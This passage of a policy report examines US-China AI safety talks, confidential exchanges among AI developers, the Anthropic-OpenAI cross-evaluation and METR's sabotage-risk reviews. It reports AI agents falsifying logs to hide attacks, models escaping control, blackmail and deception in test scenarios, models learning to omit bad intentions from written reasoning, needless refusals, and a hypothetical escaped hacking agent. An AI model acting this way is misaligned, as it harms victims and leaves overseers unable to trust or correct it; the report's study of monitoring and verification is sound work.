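Company staff could contribute the most to these meetings, but they are also among the least free to talk. American export law covers technical information as well as goods. If a technology is controlled, explaining it to a Chinese engineer can count as an export even in California, although published information is generally exempt. A company can also lose trade secret protection for a method if it does not take reasonable steps to keep it secret, and its employees usually sign confidentiality agreements. The Chatham House Rule does not remove these limits, because it allows everyone present to use what they hear. Chinese participants face similar limits, including a broad state secrets law.

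A cautious lawyer would therefore tell staff to discuss only what the company has already published, which would make the trip to Geneva hard to justify.

Even a legal disclosure may teach a rival something dangerous. Guest and Williams give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also makes models more useful for every other purpose, including military ones. Guest and Williams think it is safer to share work on detecting abnormal behaviour, preventing harmful interactions between AI systems, and discouraging systems from seeking power, because this work does little to make an individual system more capable.

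Guest and Williams similarly distinguish tests of whether a model could help someone attack, for instance with a biological weapon, from tests of whether it could evade its developer, for instance by copying itself to an outside server. Testers often need special instructions or extra training to draw out a model's abilities, so a guide to testing for attack skills is partly a guide to acquiring them. A rival has less use for a model that escapes the rival's control. But Guest and Williams concede that tests of how well a model acts independently may also help developers build better AI agents.

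Suppose an American developer tests whether its new model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. With its safeguards switched off, the model succeeds on 12 of 40 flaws, so the developer delays the release. At a closed meeting, the developer's staff could describe the test in general terms or hand over the flaws, the attacks used to check the answers and the instructions that worked best on the model.

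| | General description | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener can do | Build a similar test and ask whether the story is consistent | Run the same test on any model it has access to |
| Help for an attacker | Little | Working attacks and instructions for producing more |
| Later use of the test | Unaffected | Unreliable, because a developer could train its model on the answers |

Describing the tests is clearly safer than sharing the test items, but a description is weak evidence that the tests were run. American companies publish similar descriptions with many of their models, so a developer that had tested nothing could invent one. Sharing the items would give the other side something it could check, but would also give it dangerous information.

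The two developers also have intermediate options. They could each write their own items to a common specification, run them on their own models and compare the difficulties they had. They could also run each other's tests for evasion, as some Western developers have done among themselves. Or the staff could leave out the technical content and explain how the company made its decision: who wanted to release the model anyway, who had the authority to stop them, and what the company lost by delaying. Guest and Williams recommend sharing such lessons about safety practices, which requires revealing few technical secrets. Admitting to an internal quarrel is also against the company's interest, so such an account deserves more weight than a score of 12 out of 40.

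### Disclosure by accident

Staff can reveal a capability without mentioning it. Guest and Williams point out that if staff reveal that their company has started testing for a particular danger, others may conclude that its models are close to posing that danger. A sudden increase in safety measures, or bringing up cyberattacks in every discussion, may lead others to similar conclusions.

Suppose a Chinese expert thinks there is a 20% chance that an American company has an unreleased model with a particular dangerous skill. An employee of that company then asks detailed questions about how to test for the skill. If a company with such a model would ask these questions 90% of the time and a company without one 30% of the time, the expert's estimate should rise to 43%, even though the employee has claimed nothing. An unintended clue can be more convincing than a deliberate statement because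 the listener has less reason to suspect a lie.

The listener may still be wrong, since the employee may have asked out of curiosity or because of something in that morning's news. A participant could also drop such hints on purpose, or boast of secret projects that nobody in the room can check. Guest and Williams can't say whether closed talks cause people to overestimate a rival's AI more often than they correct overestimates. They suggest debriefing participants afterwards to check for distorted impressions. Nobody seems to have published the results of such a debriefing, which would be among the most useful evidence on whether these meetings work.

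Governments and companies may also disagree about what counts as a leak. A company might be happy for a Chinese rival to learn that its model is strong, while the Pentagon would prefer to leave the rival unsure.

### Company contacts by late 2026

Since Geneva, company staff have worked alongside Chinese institutions more openly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), published in July, had contributors from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and CAICT. It lists research priorities, and people can contribute to such a list without sharing confidential information. But one of the priorities is secure infrastructure for evaluating models, which rivals would need before they could test each other's systems without giving away secrets.

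Commercial hostility has made frank conversation harder. In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it had put tracking code in Claude Code, its programming tool, to catch people copying its models by training other models on their answers. China's national vulnerability database then warned users of a "backdoor". At a seminar in Beijing on 15 July, reported in Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global*, a Chinese security specialist said the code's real purpose was to target China. John Higgins, who chairs the International AI Governance Association, proposed direct dialogue among leading developers, governments and universities to reduce such misunderstandings. This dispute is unusually well suited to a technical exchange because the tool runs on the user's own computer, where engineers from both countries could examine what it collects.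 They would still have to take Anthropic's word for what happens to the data afterwards.

Anthropic also lobbies for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, who argued that the company makes technical safety talks "harder, not easier" by describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes. His argument is plausible for Anthropic's own staff, because Chinese listeners may now take their warnings for an attempt to slow down a competitor. It's less convincing for dialogue in general, because the US and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks while Washington was still restricting exports of its more advanced chips.

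A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review counts about a dozen unofficial AI discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for voluntary slowdowns until developers had established shared safety standards. An American company considering this would want to know whether ByteDance or DeepSeek would slow down too, and a Tsinghua professor cannot speak for either company.

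## Confidential exchanges between rival AI developers and with government testers

American AI developers share information with each other and a few outside testers that they would not share with a Chinese company. Some of these exchanges follow ideas from a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI that OpenAI held with the University of California, Berkeley. These are voluntary steps, like hotlines or advance notice of military exercises, that reduce uncertainty between rivals without limiting their forces. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) describes the participants' proposals. By late 2026, something like each proposal existed.

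| Measure proposed in 2023 | Nearest equivalent by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 |
| Sharing reports of incidents | A private agreement among six American companies |
| System cards, which describe a model's uses, limits and test results | Routine for major American models |
| Watermarks and records of where content came from | In use for many AI images, but often easy to remove |
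| Joint attempts to make models misbehave, and crisis games | OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, and the Brookings-Tsinghua war games |
| Sharing datasets and tests | Test datasets developed under the six companies' agreement, and tests that Anthropic has published |

Only the hotline and the war games involve both Americans and Chinese. None of the workshop's named authors worked for a Chinese organisation, although some participants stayed anonymous.

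Shoker and colleagues concluded that system cards would do little to reassure a rival. A card often describes a model before its final safety training, but outsiders can use only the later version, so they cannot reproduce the results. A hostile developer might also exaggerate or understate what its model can do. They recommended joint testing to back up the cards. They also noted that diplomats struggle to reassure another country about AI capabilities if they do not know what their own companies have built.

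### What the companies may tell each other

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, agreed to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, helped set up the Brookings dialogue. Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that the six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

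The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what they may share:

- flaws in models, including "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats from people trying to break into models or tamper with them
- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

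A company may use what it receives only for nine safety or security purposes, such as strengthening its safeguards or designing better tests.

Only the last category directly concerns how strong a rival's models are. Suppose OpenAI told Anthropic that a new model could carry out a difficult step in making a pathogen. Anthropic could then test its own models for the same skill. But its managers would also know how far OpenAI had got, even if a rule limited how they could use the information. In the race models described earlier, a developer that learns its rival is close behind may cut corners on safety.

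Competition law is one reason for the narrow scope. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could treat an exchange of prices or launch dates as evidence of one. A warning about a jailbreak is much easier to defend than a joint decision to delay new models, because companies that delay together are agreeing to hold back products, even if they do so for safety. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It also warns that companies will share less if joining a discussion obliges them to report to a regulator.

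The Forum publishes the categories but not the agreement. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how anyone enforces it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that, before the agreement, the Forum arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says that members have since exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. It describes no individual case, and none of its examples involves one company telling another about a dangerous capability. The agreement may have corrected companies' beliefs about their rivals' models, but no public evidence shows that it has.

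The best-documented use of the Forum is against model copying in China. Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", the kind of copying that Anthropic's tracking code was meant to catch. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies have a security argument, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but they also have a commercial motive. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, US officials estimate that American developers lose billions of dollars in profit a year.

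### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day. The companies had shown each other the results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

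Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through the interface that paying software developers use, and each switched off some external filters that would have blocked the other's tests. Neither shared unreleased models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, but could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and its report includes passages of their reasoning.

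Anthropic relied mainly on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that played a user in long conversations with each model. The auditor started from 250 prepared scenarios. The misuse scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A second copy of Claude graded the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested. OpenAI relied more on fixed tests, such as whether a model would reveal a password it had been told to protect.

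| Test | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a password | OpenAI | Perfect scores for both Claude models and o3 |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models declined up to 70%; o3 declined far fewer but made more errors |
| Thirteen scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, 100 runs each | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
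| Fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, in a modified version |

Anthropic's most worrying finding was that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users plan serious crimes, and in most cases a simple request was enough. Anthropic also judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models. OpenAI reported that the Claude models slightly outperformed o3 at obeying a developer's instructions when a user contradicted them. The favorable findings deserve more weight than the criticisms because a company has little reason to invent praise for a competitor.

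Each company learned mostly about its own models. OpenAI saw how its models behaved in situations its staff had not thought to test, including conversations that turned spiritual and scenarios that invited a model to report wrongdoing. Anthropic's tests also confirmed OpenAI's own finding that its reasoning models did well. Anthropic gained new evidence about how well Claude followed instructions and resisted manipulation, and found faults in its own testing tools. Neither company could have learned all this from public material, because some of the tests were private and the filters would have interfered.

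The exercise revealed less about the competition itself. Anyone with an account could already use the models tested, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out. Anthropic learned a good deal about OpenAI's older models, but nothing about GPT-5, which replaced them.

Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of their work because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in an unfamiliar model. They thought publishing the tests would often be more practical. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standard equipment, which it thought government institutes were well placed to provide.

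### Why a test is better evidence than a description

Suppose a developer says that its model almost never helps with a certain crime. A developer whose model helped 5% of the time could say the same, so the statement should not change a sceptical rival's mind. Now suppose the rival makes 100 independent attempts and the model refuses every time. A model that helped 5% of the time would pass this test with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a rival that started from even odds should now be more than 99% confident that the developer was telling the truth. The test is much weaker against rarer behaviour, because a model that helped 1% of the time would pass it 37% of the time.

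The tester also chooses the questions, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare. In its exercise, OpenAI instructed models to act as a mathematics tutor and not give away answers. All of them withheld the answers when told several far-fetched stories, such as one about a prize for tutor of the month. The most successful trick was a calm message from a supposed fellow tutor asking to see how the model would teach the problem. All but one of the models fell for it. A developer might not know about such a weakness when describing its own safeguards.

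But testers can also draw false conclusions. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, which almost certainly caused GPT-4o and o3 to make clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. Someone who read only the scores could have underestimated the models. OpenAI's deception scenarios could also have made its own models look worse than Anthropic's, because OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had developed almost all of the scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

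A tester must also know that it has the right model. OpenAI could hardly have given Anthropic an especially well-behaved version of a model that millions of people were using. With an unreleased model, a tester has no public version to compare it with, so a dishonest developer could supply a weaker or safer model instead.

### Testing by governments before release

Governments can ask for access that developers would not give a competitor. In August 2024, the American institute now called CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test major new models before and after release. Later that year, CAISI and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before they came out.

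Government testers do not sell a competing model, and they can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons, which a company may not be allowed to see. They can also tell ministers and diplomats what their own country's companies have built, which addresses the problem that Shoker and colleagues identified. An official who knows what an unreleased American model can do is better prepared to give or refuse assurances to Beijing.

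Foreign governments have less reason to be satisfied. A Chinese institute cannot repeat a test on an unreleased American model. It has only a summary from a US agency, based on access that the developer granted. Beijing might believe the summary if it reported embarrassing findings, but would probably disregard a clean result.

### Vouching for a passage that nobody else may read

A company may let an outsider read a confidential safety report and publish an opinion on it. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk in this way. Sabotage risk here means the risk that a model will act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

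On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave METR its full sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, including passages it planned to withhold from the public. METR asked more than two dozen further questions. Anthropic revised the report, and METR then judged the withheld passages by four criteria. The table gives METR's judgments from its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| Question | METR's answer |
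|---|---|
| How much did Anthropic hide? | Five passages, each marked by a footnote |
| Were its reasons correct? | Largely. Four cited intellectual property, though one of these was only commercially sensitive. The fifth cited public safety, to which METR would add operational security. |
| Did secrecy cost the public much? | No, though Anthropic could cheaply have published part of one passage |
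| Did the hidden text affect METR's disagreements with the report? | It had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

Readers of these answers learn roughly what kind of information is missing and that it probably would not change the conclusion. The small criticisms help because it would be harder to tell whether the reviewer had looked carefully if they had approved everything.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it called several of the supporting arguments weak and said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

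METR drew some of its best criticism from public documents. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. But its system card showed that five had first said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers when someone followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

Confidential access mattered more in an earlier review, which covered a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that Anthropic had to confirm. One concerned the reasoning a model writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes the text less useful as a warning. Anthropic first replied that pressure of this kind had been negligible.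 When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

This is a clear example of a confidential technical exchange correcting a factual error. Anthropic may well have believed its first answer, in which case a listener would have found no signs of dishonesty. Correcting the error took a specific question and a company willing to check its own records.

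METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and allowed METR to contact other staff privately. By the time METR published, it had spoken to only one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies. One interview provides some evidence, but a company with something to hide would often pass such a check, since most employees know only about their own work.

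### What a reader still has to take on trust

A reviewer who can read a withheld passage may still be unable to confirm that it is true. Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, but METR said it could not directly verify the figure. In 2026 METR also received information by private message that was in neither version of Anthropic's report, and it did not judge whether each piece should have been included. The footnotes mark only the places where Anthropic cut text, so readers cannot use them to identify information that was never in the report.

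The reviewer also works under the company's rules. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked both reviews before publication. Anthropic made no changes to the first. In the second, METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how the model differed from its predecessor. Anthropic also had the right to veto the second review, an arrangement METR hopes to end.

A veto over publication makes a favourable review less convincing, because readers may never see an unfavourable one. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, from the start, that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if none had appeared. METR (2026) has since reviewed another Anthropic document, on the risks of automating AI research, and again published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can see which objections the company answered.

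Incident records are a particular weakness. In 2025 METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers, because "we found nothing concerning" means little without a thorough search. The following spring it recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all activity in Claude Code, up from 10%. If monitors checked a random 10% of activity and caught every incident in it, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten separate incidents all went unrecorded, in which case a reviewer who read the entire record would find no sign of them.

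Evaluators who work inside a company could examine more than the file it gives them. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment. Both commitments were voluntary. METR's experience suggests that the terms of access will matter most: whether evaluators can search incident records themselves, choose whom to interview, publish without a veto and say what the company refused to show them. Until evaluators can report on those points, other developers have little to rely on beyond the two chief executives' promises.

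### The companies outside

The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese or European members, and it does not include Elon Musk's xAI. It has announced plans to share with other leading AI companies and explore exchanges with governments, but it has not said whether those companies could include Chinese ones. Its anti-copying work would make that awkward, since OpenAI has told Congress that DeepSeek is trying to "free-ride" on American models.

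The arrangement could easily look hostile from Beijing. Six American companies have a secret agreement, some of them use it to catch Chinese users, and they may pass some information to the US government. Chinese developers cannot check that the companies limit their cooperation to safety. In the quarrel over the tracking code in Claude Code, Chinese specialists quickly became suspicious of a measure against copying. However, no Chinese developer has publicly said that the Forum made it race faster or refuse to talk, and American chip controls give Chinese companies a much larger reason for distrust.

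Better information within the group might also make uncertainty about outsiders more dangerous. If American developers know roughly how strong each other's unreleased models are, most of their remaining uncertainty is about China. A manager who wants to release a model early could no longer justify it by guessing about a domestic competitor, but could still do so by guessing about a Chinese one.

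A review like METR's could in principle help Chinese and American developers judge each other. But the Chinese government is unlikely to trust an American non-profit bound by an agreement with Anthropic, and the US government would be just as unlikely to trust a Chinese state institute. The two sides would need a reviewer they both trusted, or each would have to choose its own, and the companies would have to let foreigners read passages they withhold from the public. Export law could prohibit this even if the companies agreed.

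American and Chinese developers could share jailbreaks more easily than information about their models' capabilities. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so both sides gain from learning about it early. Neither has to reveal how strong its next model is, and each can check a warning within minutes by trying the jailbreak on its own model. However, such exchanges would do little to correct mistaken beliefs about the other side's capabilities.

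## The official US-China AI dialogue and the incident channel, 2024-2026

The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members, so if an American company's AI agent caused damage in China, or a Chinese agent did so in the United States, a warning would probably have to go through governments. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for such warnings. By early December they had not said publicly who would answer it or what should be sent through it.

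### Geneva, and two years without talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to go through the most extreme risks in detail. The Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade.

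Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead argues that generalists ran the talks on both sides and that neither delegation came from an institution that could test advanced models or tell developers what to do. Both accounts could be true if American policy officials led a team that included some technical people, but they point to different remedies. Each government could fix a mismatch between the delegations by choosing its delegates more carefully, but that would not have helped much if the institutions themselves were missing.

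Each side at least learned what the other wanted to discuss, but they held no second meeting, and the channel lapsed when the US administration changed. Apart from the November 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, official contact on AI risks produced nothing for two years.

In the meantime, beliefs changed without official talks. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. An American official who thought in 2024 that nobody in China took such risks seriously could have learned otherwise by reading about this work.

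### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese spokesman confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", as The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Bessent as saying that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months.

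In July there were rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the most senior men in the Communist Party. Instead, He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of trade negotiations, met Bessent on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. This time the heads of delegation matched, but both were economic negotiators and neither ran an organisation that tests AI models.

China's commerce ministry called the session the "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and placed it under the existing mechanism for trade consultations. That gives the AI talks regular meetings and negotiators who can reach both presidents. It also ties the AI talks to tariffs, so they could end if the trade talks collapse. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip export controls off the agenda, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a column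 on a Chinese business site. Those controls had diverted the Geneva talks.

Both governments published the results as Xi's visit to Washington ended, and the table compares their wording. The American text comes from War on the Rocks (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese text comes from War on the Rocks, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

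| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
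| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Misuse | No line reported | The two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" |
| Human control | No line reported | "AI must be kept under human control" |

The two texts describe the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words, so officials probably drafted those lines together. Neither text defines "incident". The Chinese lines on misuse and human control come from Beijing's account of the presidents' conversation, so they may record what Xi said rather than what Trump accepted.

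Washington reported an agreement on the name, while Beijing reported only respect for the other side's choice of words. The difference is harmless in itself, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. But a similar discrepancy arose two months later on a much more important subject.

### Shenzhen and the round planned for 27 November

On 10 November Bessent told a dinner in New York that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. He said the two governments were building a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). He also expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

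Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Reports of the meeting describe no progress on the channel or on testing. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* summarises it, describes the two countries as preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control.

It is unclear whether Shenzhen counted as the session due in November. ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported that Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI again in Shenzhen. But the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a round for 27 November. Five days after the presidents met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next dialogue was scheduled for November.

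As of 4 December, neither government seems to have published a readout of the round planned for 27 November, and no news report confirms that it took place. The officials may have met quietly, but China's commerce ministry announced the September session one day after that round of trade talks ended, so a week of silence suggests a postponement.

A postponement would fit the state of relations at the time. Washington had just announced plans for new 20% tariffs on Chinese goods, and on 30 November three US agencies warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China. Beijing responded by complaining about US limits on its access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. When He Lifeng met the president of the consultancy Eurasia Group on 4 December, he spoke of settling differences through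 the trade consultations. The account of his remarks in 24 Chasa's *Хъ Лифън се срещна с президента на „Евразия Груп“ Иън Бремър* does not mention AI. Trump and Xi may discuss AI themselves at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

### An agent crosses the border

Suppose an American company is training an AI agent on hacking exercises inside a closed network. The agent escapes, and a few hours later it is copying passwords from the servers of a hospital group in Chengdu, though nobody told it to go there. This is plausible, because agents built with OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Australia learned late that one such agent had got into a government health data portal.

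Either the company or the hospital might notice first. The company is better placed to notice, provided its monitoring works, but the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the US government broadcaster. The hospital would see strange traffic from American servers, and an attack by a US intelligence agency might look the same.

If the company notices the incident first, it has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, the technology analyst at DGA, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Without such rules, the company's lawyers might spend days deciding whether to admit to breaking into a foreign hospital.

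Next, someone in Washington must decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing. Huxiu cites a British organisation, CLTR, that counted 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day, so the two governments cannot report everything. Triolo suggests reporting when an agent gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country, which would cover the hospital at once. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down. By that test, Washington could stay silent until the machines in Chengdu stopped working. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, but in the first hours nobody may know which has occurred.

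Most of these definitions would not cover an incident that drew much attention that September. In the spring, during the American operation against Iran, a US military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Huxiu, retelling a CNN investigation, says that aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. No AI system had entered a Chinese network. An officer who believed the report would not have known there was an AI incident to disclose, and once the senior analyst found the error, the danger was over.

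Neither government has linked the channel to the ship, and the two had already agreed on a dialogue in May. Huxiu nevertheless suggests a connection, pointing out that CNN published the story two days before the New York talks.

Suppose Washington decides to send a notice in the hospital example. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The table shows what the notice might contain and how much of it Chinese investigators could check.

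| Content of the notice | What the recipient can check |
|---|---|
| Times and network addresses of the intrusion | All of it, against the hospital's records |
| List of stolen passwords and hidden access points | Each item, but not whether the list is complete |
| Statement that the company has shut down the agent | Whether the traffic stops, though an attacker can also go quiet |
| The agent's instructions and written reasoning | Very little, because only the company has the originals |
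| Assurance that no US agency was involved | Nothing |

The recipient can therefore confirm what happened much more easily than why. The list of access points is the most useful item for judging intention, because an attacker who hands it over loses a way back in. However, a clever attacker would list only some of the access points.

The timing of the notice is also evidence of whether an intrusion was an accident. Suppose Chinese investigators initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. If Washington would warn them before they noticed the intrusion in 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, an early warning would raise their estimate of the chance of an accident to 92%. Once they have discovered the intrusion and complained, almost any government would call it an accident. If Washington would do so in 90% of accidents and 70% of attacks, their estimate would rise to only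 56%. Delaying the notice for days of legal review in California would therefore make Washington much less credible.

Beijing might still not want to discuss the details, because confirming which of the agent's actions the hospital had recorded would show the Americans how good Chinese monitoring is. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

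If the agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model, the developer cannot see what people do with the copies they download. If a criminal in a third country used such a model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese developer would have no logs to share, and the Chinese government might first hear of the attack from the United States. An American company that runs its closed models on its own servers would know much more. The United States might therefore report incidents involving its own models more often than China, even if both governments disclosed everything they knew.

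### Who answers

Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but a vice-premier will not be on duty overnight to receive alerts. Huxiu added that no Chinese body had clearly taken responsibility for the hotline, and asked who decides whether a threat to national security is serious and whether each side may set its own threshold.

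The American and Soviet governments solved this problem by giving their channels permanent offices. War on the Rocks recounts that Washington used the 1963 hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and that the hotline led in 1987 to an agreement on permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet Defence Ministry. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to computer networks. The system carried accusations as well as reassurance, as in October 2016, when President Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the US election.

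An AI channel needs staff who can tell a malfunction from an attack and get a company or a ministry to act. Asia Society argues that neither country has an institution that combines these abilities, which it calls an "expertise-authority gap". On the American side, CAISI has the most expertise in testing advanced models, but its arrangements with developers are voluntary and it cannot stop a release. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. The National Security Agency has far more power, but as a spy agency it would be poorly suited to reassuring Beijing. The Treasury has the president's trust, but its staff is small and has many other duties.

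In China, the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the security services and the armed forces can each claim responsibility for some AI issues. According to Asia Society, Beijing has not clearly authorised any of them to evaluate the risks of advanced models.

In the hospital case, a Treasury official might therefore call a trade official in Beijing, and each would have to find someone who understood the message. Asia Society concludes that when leaders endorse talks without building such institutions, they get a channel but no lasting process. The evidence so far fits this conclusion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the two governments have moved slowly because neither wants to bind itself. Still, institutions are easier to create than trust, and the governments could start cheaply with a duty officer who has a list of engineers' phone numbers.

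### "Without a human being involved"

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing its scope in different ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but in the same sentence he limited the ban on autonomy to "major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

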